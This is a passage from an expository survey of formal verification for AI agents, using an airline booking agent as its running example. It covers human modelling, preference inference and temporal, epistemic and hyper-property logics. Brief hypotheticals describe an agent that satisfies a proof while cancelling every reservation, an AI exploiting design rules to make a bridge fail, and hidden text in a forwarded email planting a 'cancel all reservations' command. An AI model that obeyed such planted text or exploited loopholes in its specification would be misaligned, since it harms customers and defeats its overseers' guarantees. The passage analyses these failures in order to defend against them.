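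The reply also works against most of Pérez-Acle's theorem, as the paper explains. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating-system kernel, admits only programs that it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code does the same with proofs that the programmer supplies. Nobody needs to run a program that searches for its own safety certificate, so rejecting it does no harm.

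Rejecting useful programs is a drawback. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens on complete sets of tiny programs, using deliberately crude lists such as "admit only programs that never mention the forbidden operation". As the programs grew from three states to five, the share of safe programs admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3%, and the share of programs admitted among those that comply with confidentiality fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. A better list would admit more, and designers who know the list can write their programs to fit it.

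As a response to Panigrahy and Sharan, the reply is good engineering advice but does not refute their theorem. An airline loses nothing if its verifier answers "don't know" about a program built to defeat the verifier. But under their definitions, a single system still cannot be accurate, trusted and able to match people on every task.

The reply also doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Engineers can design version 1 to be verifiable, but version 1 must still trust proofs in its own theory if it is to design and approve version 2 without the engineers. The solution is to require every successor to submit a proof to a fixed proof checker that people have accepted. The agent then doesn't need to vouch for the checker, but it also can't replace the checker with a better one, so people have to remain involved in that part of the design.

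The reply also assumes that the designer controls the program. A passenger might send their own AI agent to deal with the airline's, and the airline's rule might be "give the passport number only to an agent that will keep it confidential". The airline did not design the passenger's agent and may be unable to determine whether it complies, even with its full code. The airline can refuse every agent that lacks a proof of confidentiality, but it would then turn away most of its customers. Or it can weaken the rule to cover only what its own agent does. Trained neural networks raise a similar problem, because engineers design the training process but don't choose the algorithm that results. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, which is why they want to replace the network with ordinary code.

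The freedom to choose what to verify can also make a proof worthless. Jilk imagines an agent with a component that can output only G, for "I will choose a Good action", or B, for a Bad one. The developers make it always output G and easily prove that it does, but the rest of the agent decides what happens. A booking agent with this component could still cancel every reservation in the database.

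## Modelling the people the agent deals with

Much of the booking agent's environment consists of people, whose behaviour doesn't fit the short contracts that describe its tools. A customer may misread the fee, answer a question with the wrong booking in mind, change their mind or lie.

An environment model that includes people may have to predict what they will do, such as whether a customer will read an email within a day. It may also have to determine what people want, so that an atom like "the customer consented" has a truth value. A model can predict behaviour well and still not help determine what people want.

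### People who may do anything

When engineers can't predict part of an environment, they often assume it could do anything. The verifier then covers every possible behaviour, so the theorem holds however people act. For example, the proof of the airline's lookup rule holds whether the customer is honest, confused or malicious.

This approach fails when the property depends on what people do. The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars. If other drivers may do anything at all, an accident is always possible, so the verifier finds a counterexample to every design. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a highway surrounded by other cars. It cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot.

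The booking agent has the same problem with the rule "never cancel a reservation that the customer wants to keep". If the model includes every customer who might agree to a cancellation by mistake, only an agent that never cancels anything can satisfy the rule.

Seshia and his colleagues recommend using probabilities for behaviour that people can estimate reliably and letting the rest vary freely. They also want tools that find the weakest assumptions under which a proof works, and monitors that check those assumptions while the system runs. A monitor helps only if there is still time to react when an assumption fails. For example, if the driver ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit, the car behind may already be too close to stop in time.

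### Assuming that drivers are reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It formalises the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers can't guard against everything, so they make reasonable assumptions about the worst that other drivers will do. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers.

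One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, during which it might even be accelerating, and then brakes until it stops. The safe following distance is the gap that just prevents a collision in this worst case:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's maximum acceleration while responding. After responding, the rear car brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

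Take two cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, all in metres per second squared:

- While responding, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres and speeds up to 22 metres per second.
- It then needs 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop.
- The front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 metres to stop.
- The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Suppose instead that drivers never brake harder than 6. The front car would then need 33.3 metres to stop, and the safe distance drops to about 48.2 metres. A car following at 50 metres therefore satisfies the rule under this assumption but violates it under the earlier one. If the engineers assume 6 and the driver ahead brakes at 8, the theorem is still true but does not apply to that driver, and the rear car could hit the front car at about 26 km/h.

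Letting B be infinite would make the assumption completely safe. The agent would then have to allow for every car in front stopping instantly, and the safe distance would be 81.5 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, since these determine what a driver is entitled to expect of others.

Under RSS, when the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was safe until that moment, so by the definition of d there is enough room to do this without a collision. The same argument applies each time a safe gap becomes too small, so by induction the car never hits anyone from behind on a journey of any length, provided that the car in front never brakes harder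 than B and never reverses.

When two cars drive towards each other, the proof has to assume more about the other driver, because both cars must brake. With the numbers above and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 163 metres, half of which the oncoming car needs to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, proves the same-direction and opposite-direction cases as separate theorems. It assumes that a car must stop and change gear before going from one case to the other.

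RSS changes the property as well as the environment model. The theorem now guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, rather than that it will never have one. If everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents, but a driver who breaks the rules can still hit the car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours on real roads would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the software would mean starting again. Simulated driving is cheaper, but the simulator has to contain realistic people. Suppose it predicts accidents accurately for the current software, but a new version occasionally makes a strange move that confuses human drivers. The simulator may not model their reactions correctly, because nobody has seen a car do that before. Similarly, records of how customers answer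 today's booking agent may not show how they would answer a more persuasive one.

An airline could use the RSS approach too. Suppose the agent emails the customer after each cancellation, and the customer has 24 hours to undo it. If every customer who objects presses "undo" in time, no unwanted cancellation becomes final, and the proof doesn't need to establish what "just get rid of it" meant. A window of 72 hours would protect more customers, but the airline would have to keep their seats empty for longer. As with the braking limit, somebody has to decide how quickly a reasonable customer responds.

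### A pilot's picture of the autopilot

People also make mistakes because they misunderstand the machine. Around 2000, the computer scientist John Rushby showed that a model checker can find some of these misunderstandings. He represented an autopilot as one small state machine and the pilot's mental model of it as another. The checker feeds both the same sequence of events and looks for a point where their states don't match.

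He tested the method on an incident in a simulator of the MD-88 airliner. The crew had told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there. Shortly before that altitude, the autopilot automatically entered a "capture" mode, in which it begins to level off. Almost immediately, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. In capture mode, this adjustment puts the autopilot back into an ordinary climb and cancels the instruction to level off. The aircraft overshot 5,000 feet by about 500 feet.

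In the pilot's simpler mental model, the aircraft will stop at the altitude the pilot has set, and changing the rate of climb affects only how soon it gets there. The property to check is that the pilot expects the aircraft to level off if and only if the autopilot will make it do so. The checker finds a counterexample in which the pilot sets the altitude, the autopilot enters capture mode, and the pilot then changes the rate of climb. Designers can respond by changing the autopilot, its display or the pilots' training.

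The same method would work for the booking agent. Suppose a customer writes "cancel my flight" and closes the window before the agent asks "Are you sure?" The reservation is then cancelled in the customer's mental model but still active in the agent's state machine, which is waiting for a confirmation. A checker would quickly find that this trace violates the property "whenever the customer believes the reservation is cancelled, it is". The airline could then send a reminder before charging for a missed flight.

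A model like this needs only a few states and does not explain how people think. Analysts can get it from a training manual or from experts on human error. But a successful check covers only people whose mental model matches the one in the proof. A pilot who learned from a colleague instead of the manual may have a different mental model, and a customer probably hasn't read a manual.

### People who usually choose what they prefer

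The modeller can also infer what people want from what they do, instead of writing down their behaviour or beliefs by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm receives a person's policy, meaning how they act in each state, and looks for a reward function that explains it. This requires an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The simplest is that people always choose optimally, but then the algorithm can treat a single mistake as evidence of a strange desire.

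A common alternative is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer:

P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. Suppose travel insurance is worth one unit more to a customer than no insurance. If β is 0, the customer chooses at random and buys it half the time. If β is 2, they buy it 88% of the time, and if β is 10, they almost always do.

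An algorithm can use the formula to infer preferences from choices. If a customer buys insurance on 88% of trips, the algorithm calculates that β times the difference in value is about 2, and concludes that the customer prefers having insurance. But suppose the airline's website ticks the insurance box in advance, and this customer would rather save the money but usually overlooks the box. The model can't represent a mistake that somebody makes most of the time, so the algorithm still infers that the customer wants insurance, and more data only strengthens that inference. A verifier could then prove that the booking agent always acts on the customer's inferred preferences, even though the agent keeps adding insurance that the customer doesn't want.

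### Why behaviour does not settle what people want

Learning people's biases from the data as well would be an improvement, but it requires further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that data on behaviour alone can't separate biases from preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy is π = p(R), and an observer wants to recover p and R from it. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, to rule out lack of data as the problem.

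Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π, so any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants. The proof takes one line, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

The customer who leaves the insurance box ticked shows how different the explanations can be. For simplicity, suppose the customer now leaves it ticked on every trip:

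| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the customer actually does, 0 for anything else | Wants the box ticked |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the customer actually does, 0 for anything else | Wants the box unticked and always does the opposite |
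| Overlooks ticked boxes but otherwise chooses well | Higher for a lower total price | Wants to save money and missed the box |
| Does what the planner in the row above would do for the opposite reward | Higher for a higher total price | Wants to spend as much as possible and is bad at it, except for the box |

Most people would choose the fourth row. The usual rule for deciding between explanations that fit equally well is Occam's razor, which is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and reward function together. Adding a few instructions to any such program turns it into a description of the policy, and adding a few more turns that into any of the pairs in the first three rows. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

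The explanation in the fourth row probably needs a much longer program. It has to say how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this extra complexity but do not prove it, since a formal definition of a reasonable explanation would already solve much of the problem. They do prove that the last row is about as simple as the fourth, because reversing two signs turns one into the other. Occam's razor therefore can't tell whether the customer wants to save money or waste it. (All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any explanation a very short program.)

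People nevertheless judge each other's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An algorithm would need such assumptions too, and it can't learn them from behaviour alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion from what he calls the easy goal inference problem. Given unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this wide open. A perfect model of the person lets a machine imitate them, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn that just by predicting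 the behaviour more accurately. He thinks simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the theorem, because an answer is also behaviour. One explanation for a customer replying "yes, cancel it" is that they want to cancel their flight and are telling the truth. Another is that they want to keep it and always say the opposite of what they mean. The second explanation is absurd, but the transcript alone doesn't rule it out. We reject it because of what we assume about people.

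This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an AI will learn human values purely by observation. It is less serious for someone writing a correctness property, who can state the assumption openly. The airline can stipulate that a customer consents by pressing "confirm" on a page that shows the flight and the fee. Courts and legislators make similar decisions about contracts. However, no record of clicks can establish that a click should count as consent, whereas engineers can support the braking limit in RSS by measuring how hard drivers brake.

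### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

Every practical model of human behaviour is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether small errors have small effects. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for the standard models. Let f be the algorithm's model of how the person turns rewards into behaviour, and g the way the person really does it. If the person's true reward function is R*, the algorithm receives g(R*) and looks for a reward function R such that f(R) = g(R*). They ask how much R can differ from R*.

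They found that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error, while the assumption of optimal choice tolerates none. Suppose a person's mistakes don't fit the Boltzmann formula, but in every state they still choose the best action more often than any other. The Boltzmann model treats the most frequent action as the best, so it identifies the right one. The model of optimal choice can't account for this person, because it doesn't allow an inferior action even once in a hundred times. Both models fail for the customer who overlooks the ticked box, because that customer's most frequent action is the mistake.

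This analysis only established whether the inferred reward was equivalent to the true one, so it couldn't distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. Subtracting one reward function from the other would not measure this. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers greatly but no preferences, while a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative but ranks policies in the opposite order.

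A model counts as robust to some kind of error, within a tolerance ε, if the inferred reward is never more than ε away from the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that in inverse reinforcement learning, even very mild errors in the model can lead to very large mistakes about the reward.

For example, if a customer choosing between a morning and an evening flight picks the morning one 51% of the time, the Boltzmann model implies a slight preference for mornings. If a small flaw in the website shifts the figure to 49%, the model implies a slight preference for evenings. This change of two percentage points reverses the inferred ranking and moves the distance from 0 to its maximum of 1. The customer may still care a great deal about the flight and be choosing almost at random because the website is confusing.

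Small errors in a parameter can also look like preferences. Suppose a customer accepts a $90 voucher now instead of a $100 refund in ten weeks. With a discount factor of 0.99 per week, the refund is worth about $90.40 today, so under a model of optimal choice the customer must like vouchers or dislike refunds. With a factor of 0.98, the refund is worth about $81.70, and discounting alone explains the choice.

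These results concern inferring what people want, and a model can predict people's next action perfectly well while getting that wrong. A verifier therefore has reason to avoid properties like "the agent maximises the customer's inferred reward", because an undetected error in the human model can reverse what the theorem means. A rule like "show the fee before asking for confirmation" doesn't depend on any inferred reward.

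### Defining a person by a transcript

Modellers could also try to define the whole person mathematically, without separating wants from mistakes. Christiano once proposed putting someone in a closed setting, recording everything they perceive and do in response, and defining the person as the simplest program that reproduces the record. A formula could then refer to what this program would output if given a question. "The customer consented" might mean that the program fitted to this customer outputs "yes" when asked.

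This definition is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of psychology. It is also exact, even if no computer could ever find the program. But the simplest program that fits the record may not resemble the person. In *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), Christiano describes several ways this could go wrong.

If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces the record may describe the whole universe and specify where the person is in it, which would not isolate anything about the person. If an agent with far greater resources is simulating the experiment, the program might instead describe that simulation, and the agent could change what the simulated person experiences without the person noticing. An agent might also realise that others are using its behaviour as a definition, and change its behaviour to influence them. Changing the measure of simplicity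 or restricting the kinds of program may remove individual hazards, but there seems to be no general fix.

The booking agent also faces a more ordinary hazard. A customer's record might be only 40 messages long, so an enormous number of programs fit it. The simplest might be one that outputs "yes" in reply to every question.

Christiano used a mathematically defined person more ambitiously in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying an AI's goal through a process that would work out the right goal, instead of stating the goal directly. Roughly, the AI should do what the defined person would decide after thinking for a very long time with the help of powerful computers. The AI can reason about the result without running this process, much as people can be confident about the output of a program they haven't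 run. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

Christiano identified further problems in a later version, *Safe AI from question-answering*. Nobody can ever run the long deliberation to test whether the definition gives sensible results. The imagined person would be in circumstances unlike anything in the record, and might, for example, become convinced that they were in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Developers also couldn't give the AI examples of correct answers to learn from. Christiano thought that such a system would more likely fail by not working than by causing harm. For formal verification, however, the lack of any test is a severe drawback, because a theorem about the imagined person might be valid even if the definition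 actually described somebody else, and no observation could reveal the mistake.

### Whether a guarantee requires a model of bodies and minds

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the difficulty of modelling people rules out the strongest promises of formal verification. The AI threats that worry people most all end with effects on people. Dickson wrote that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

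Even with a perfect simulator, somebody would have to measure the body and brain to be simulated. In 2024, scientists finished mapping a fragment about a millionth the size of a human brain, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes. To prove that a chatbot's answer will never mislead anyone, a modeller would also need to know who might eventually read it. The answer could end up in a private email or a political speech, and even a true statement can mislead out of context.

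A reader replied that Dickson had attacked a much stronger proposal than the one people were making. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, and proving this doesn't require a model of the human body. Steve Omohundro also replied that he and Max Tegmark mainly wanted to use proof for mundane things, such as software and hardware that an attacker can't exploit. He compared this to building bridges, where engineers have precise rules for safe designs and a proof could show that a design follows them without simulating every atom.

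Another reader objected that those rules work because the engineers who use them want the bridge to stand. An AI that wanted the bridge to fail could look for a design that obeys every rule and still collapses. The business-class upgrade was a small example of the same problem.

The reply to Dickson is right that useful guarantees don't require a simulated human. RSS models the driver ahead with little more than a braking limit, and the lookup rule doesn't model the customer's mind at all. A model can be very crude as long as it includes everything the real person might do. But this works only where someone can find a reliable bound that is tight enough to be useful. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but nobody knows a similar limit on how far a well-chosen sentence can change a customer's mind. For a rule such as "do not talk customers into cancelling", a simple model of people is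 likely to be wrong, and a model that allows any reaction makes the rule impossible to guarantee.

Narrow properties also leave out some of what people wanted. A synthesiser that refuses every listed pathogen may still produce a dangerous one that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss keeping the risk of harmful uses below a set bound. Dickson's objection is stronger against that goal, because estimating the risk requires knowing what a new sequence does to people.

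### Keeping people out of the top-level specification

Adam Chlipala, who builds large systems together with machine-checked proofs, argued in 2026 that specification writers should try to avoid describing humans at all. One of his reasons is philosophical. Living things are organised in layers, from cells to organisms to societies, and he questions why an AI's goals should be defined in terms of one particular layer. He also gives an engineering reason, which can be judged separately.

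Complicated specifications lead to complicated programs, which lead to complicated proofs. If a specification has N separate concerns and each may interact with every other, the number of combinations the proof may have to cover grows roughly as N². Ten concerns make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Chlipala thinks humans resemble the worst kind of legacy system, because they are complex, nobody designed them to be understandable to a computer, and a mistake in describing them could invalidate everything else.

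Chlipala's solution comes from work on programming languages. The language C is hard to define formally, and an error in its definition could make a theorem about a C program meaningless. But engineers can also verify the compiler and the hardware, and state the final theorem about how the whole machine behaves. The definition of C then becomes an intermediate step, and an error in it either makes the larger proof fail or makes no difference to the final result. Similarly, he suggests, an AI might build detailed models of people for its own use, and a proof could show that the models help it achieve some ultimate goal. People would have to check only the statement of that goal, which might not mention humans.

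The engineering advice is sound wherever people can state what they want without describing themselves. An airline can require a lookup before each cancellation without defining what a customer is. It can also state the 24-hour undo rule in terms of a message, a button and a clock, but to conclude that the rule protects people, it has to assume something about how quickly they respond.

The comparison with C is weaker for goals that are about people. An error in the definition of C doesn't matter if it has no effect on the finished machine, because the machine is what people care about. Suppose a booking agent's top-level goal were to fill as many seats as possible, and its model of customers ignored their distress. If the omission didn't reduce the number of filled seats, the proof would still succeed and the error would count as harmless, even though it would harm the customers. The specification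 can safely leave customers out only if the top-level goal already implies that the agent treats them well, and finding such a goal seems at least as hard as describing what customers want.

Chlipala acknowledges that people may not be clever enough to find a good specification that leaves humans out. He also notes that people evolved, while programming languages were designed, and hopes that verified AI scientists could make up for this by studying humans. The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem limits what such study could achieve. The scientists could learn to predict exactly when a customer will leave the insurance box ticked, but they would still need someone to supply an assumption before they could conclude that leaving it ticked was a mistake.

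## Choosing a language for the property

The airline also has to pick a formal language for its rules, and the language limits which rules it can write. Barke and Murali point out that plain English is enough to convey a property. A logic is useful because algorithms exist for checking its formulas. More expressive logics usually take more computation to check, and for some combinations of features no checking algorithm can exist.

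### The order of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977, describes one trace at a time. Besides the operators □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") from the aircraft rules, it has ○φ ("φ holds at the next step") and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"). *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) defines φ U ψ to hold at step i if ψ holds at some step k ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i to k − 1. The weak version, φ W ψ, also holds if ψ never happens and φ holds forever.

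For a single reservation, the lookup rule becomes:

¬cancel W lookup

The agent must not cancel a reservation before looking it up. This rule uses W (weak until) because U (until) would also require a lookup in conversations where nobody wants to cancel anything.

Standard LTL describes infinite traces, but conversations end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, therefore defines safety properties over finite traces. Over a finite trace, ◇refunded means the refund arrives before the trace ends.

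LTL can't count in cycles, so it can't require an agent to show the booking reference in every second message while leaving it optional in the others. If p means "this message shows the reference", a formula that requires p at the start and then makes p and ¬p alternate wrongly forbids the reference in the other messages.

*Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) proves that no formula in the logic can express this property. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on every trace in which p is false exactly once, after more than n steps, so it can't detect whether the missing reference fell on an odd or an even message. The paper also shows how to add operators that express such patterns without raising the complexity class of the logic's decision problem.

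### The chance of a bad outcome

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts bounds on probabilities:

P≤0.001 [◇ wrongly_cancelled]

This formula requires that, on average, at most one conversation in a thousand ever reaches a wrongful cancellation. An airline with 20,000 conversations a day could satisfy it and still have about 20 wrongful cancellations a day. The proof also needs an environment model with probabilities, such as how often customers name the wrong booking.

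PCTL compares a probability with a fixed number, so it can't compare two unknown probabilities. The airline can't use it to require that customers who write in Spanish face no greater risk than customers who write in English. The airline can impose the bound of 0.001 on both groups, but one group's risk could still be ten times the other's.

### What the agent knows

Temporal-epistemic logic combines the operators of LTL with the knowledge operator K from the section on modelling knowledge:

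□(cancel → K consented)

Whenever the agent cancels, the customer must have consented in every run that looks the same to the agent so far.

K is all or nothing, so this logic can't express "cancel only if you are at least 99% sure that the customer consented". That rule needs probabilities over the runs that the agent can't tell apart. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015) studied logics that combine time, knowledge and probability in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*. For some restricted versions, model checking is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a model satisfies a formula, but for mild generalisations of them it is undecidable.

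### Independence from planted text

A customer might forward an email to the booking agent without noticing that a stranger has hidden the words "cancel all reservations" in it. The airline wants the agent's decision not to depend on such text.

No LTL formula can express this. An agent that always cancels and an agent that never cancels both act independently of the planted text, so a correct formula would have to hold on every trace of both. But if a third agent cancels exactly when the hidden command is present, each of its traces is also a possible trace of one of the first two. The formula therefore holds on all of the third agent's traces, even though that agent obeys the stranger who planted the command.

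The requirement is a hyperproperty, which compares several traces. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for every trace" and "for some trace" to LTL. Let "trusted" stand for everything the agent reads except third-party text. The airline's rule is then:

∀π ∀π′. (cancel(π) ↔ cancel(π′)) W (trusted(π) ≠ trusted(π′))

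For any two runs π and π′, the agent makes the same decisions about cancelling until the trusted inputs first differ.

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may violate this formula even when nobody has planted anything. A weaker version, called generalised noninterference, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the planted text of one and the trusted inputs and decisions of the other. Planted text must therefore never make a decision impossible, but it may make one much more likely. An agent passes even if the hidden command raises the chance of cancellation from 0.1% to 99.9%, because cancelling and not cancelling are both possible with or without the command. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead handles randomness by giving the two runs the same random seed.

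Full independence is also too strict for many useful agents. If a partner airline emails that it has dropped a connecting flight, the booking agent should take that into account. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that sends the user's availability to anyone who emails a meeting request. This assistant would violate a rule that nothing an outsider receives may depend on the user's data.

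Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. This definition covers only leaks, so it does not address a planted command that cancels a booking without disclosing anything.

HyperLTL also has limits. Finkbeiner's example is a deadline shared by all runs. The airline can use LTL to require an answer within ten steps. But HyperLTL can't express the requirement that every customer get an answer within some unspecified number of steps that is the same for all runs.

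### What the customer can bring about

The airline may also promise that the customer can always stop the process. An LTL formula such as □(stop_pressed → ◇stopped) comes close, but an agent that never displays the stop button satisfies it. Graf (1984) proved that linear and branching-time logic can each express properties the other can't. Branching-time logic describes the possible futures at each point and can require that at least one of them leads to a stop, but that future may depend on the agent choosing to cooperate.

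Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is about what participants can guarantee:

⟨⟨ ⟩⟩□ ⟨⟨customer⟩⟩◇ stopped

The empty brackets mean "whatever anyone does". At every point the process can reach, the customer must have a strategy that leads to a stop, no matter what the agent and everyone else do.

In basic ATL, a strategy may depend on facts the customer can't see. Suppose the website shuffles two identical links, one that stops the process and one that makes the cancellation final. The formula holds because clicking the correct link counts as a strategy, even though the customer can't tell which link is correct. A version of ATL with imperfect information excludes this strategy by letting strategies depend only on what the customer observes.

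Even then, the formula requires only that a suitable strategy exists, and therefore holds for a customer who has never heard that typing "STOP" works. ATL has no operator for knowledge, so it can't express that the customer knows about the strategy. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) studies a logic for such statements and proves that checking them is decidable. It is an open question whether checking remains decidable with common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

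### The price of expressiveness

Checking an LTL formula against a finite model is PSPACE-complete, as Demri and Schnoebelen (2002) recall in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*. The memory required grows only polynomially, but every known algorithm can take exponential time. The standard algorithm's running time is exponential only in the length of the formula and linear in the number of states, so this matters less for a very short formula like the lookup rule. With fewer temporal operators, the problem can drop to NP-complete, a 1985 result that Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues (2008) report in *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL*.

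Switching to finite traces can make checking harder. According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), model checking stays PSPACE-complete for systems that terminate but becomes exponentially harder (EXPSPACE-complete) for systems that run forever.

How hard a HyperLTL formula is to check depends mainly on how often it switches between "for every trace" and "for some trace". The strict rule about planted text never switches, so a verifier can run two copies of the model side by side and check an ordinary LTL formula on the pair. If the model has 1,000 states, the pair has a million. Generalised noninterference switches once, which makes checking PSPACE-complete in the size of the model, and each further switch adds another exponential to the complexity.

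Hyperproperties are also awkward to monitor, because a violation generally involves several traces and a monitor normally records only one. The airline could run the agent twice on each conversation, once with the forwarded email and once without it, and compare the decisions.

Knowledge becomes expensive when the agent has perfect recall, meaning that its local state encodes everything it has observed so far. As *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time* points out, such an agent may need an unbounded number of local states, since it can have infinitely many different histories. Shilov and Garanina (2002), in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints*, restate what Shilov and Ron van der Meyden had proved in 1999 for two agents with perfect recall and a shared clock:

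- With common knowledge but without U, checking is PSPACE-complete. Giving up U also means giving up □ and ◇, since U defines them, so the airline could no longer write "always".
- With U and ordinary knowledge but no common knowledge, checking is decidable but non-elementary. No fixed tower of exponentials bounds the cost.
- With both U and common knowledge, checking is undecidable.

Roughly, this case is undecidable because a run can encode one snapshot of a computer's memory, and two runs that an agent can't tell apart can encode successive snapshots. Common knowledge covers chains of such runs of any length, so a formula can describe an entire computation, and a checker would have to solve the halting problem.

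The airline's own knowledge rule takes much less computation to check than these results suggest. Cohen and Lomuscio's *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall* studies a logic of knowledge and past time, for which earlier bounds grew by an exponential with each level of nested knowledge. It shows that for positive specifications, roughly those that require knowledge and never ignorance, the computation needed is polynomial in the size of the system, however deep the nesting. "Cancel only if you know that the customer consented" is a positive specification. "The agent never knows the passport number" is a negative one because it requires ignorance, and the paper's bound for negative specifications is exponential.

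Another way to save effort is to model a forgetful agent, whose memory consists of a few fixed fields. Shilov and Garanina report that, for a branching-time logic with common knowledge, checking such a model takes time linear in its size. But the modelled agent knows only what its current fields imply, so it doesn't know that the customer consented three messages ago if no field records it.

*Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves, by simulating Turing machines, that model checking ATL is undecidable in general when participants have imperfect information and perfect recall. Customers fit this description because they remember the conversation but can't see the airline's database. But the stop rule concerns what one customer can do alone, and Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous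 and Perfect Recall Semantics*, describe a decidable class of formulas that can express winning strategies for one player with imperfect information.

Teams are harder. For example, two travellers on one booking might have to stop the process together while each sees only their own messages. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, recover decidability for cases such as hierarchical observation, where the participants can be ranked so that each sees everything the next one sees. The two travellers can't be ranked this way because neither sees the other's messages.

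An airline may also want to know whether its rules are consistent before anyone builds an agent. That can be harder than checking whether a given model satisfies them. For branching-time logic with knowledge but without common knowledge, *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) gives an algorithm for checking a model, but proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula has a model.

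### Rules about belief

Barke and Murali propose three kinds of rule about what an agent believes.

*Grounded belief* requires that any belief the agent acts on be derivable from its observable history, such as the conversation, its memory or tool results. In one example, a customer wants a keyboard with "clicky" switches. Some earlier tool response must establish that the product has them, and a mention by the agent is not enough. A monitor can check this without looking inside the network, because the rule concerns the available evidence. For the same reason, an agent that guesses passes whenever the evidence happens to support the guess.

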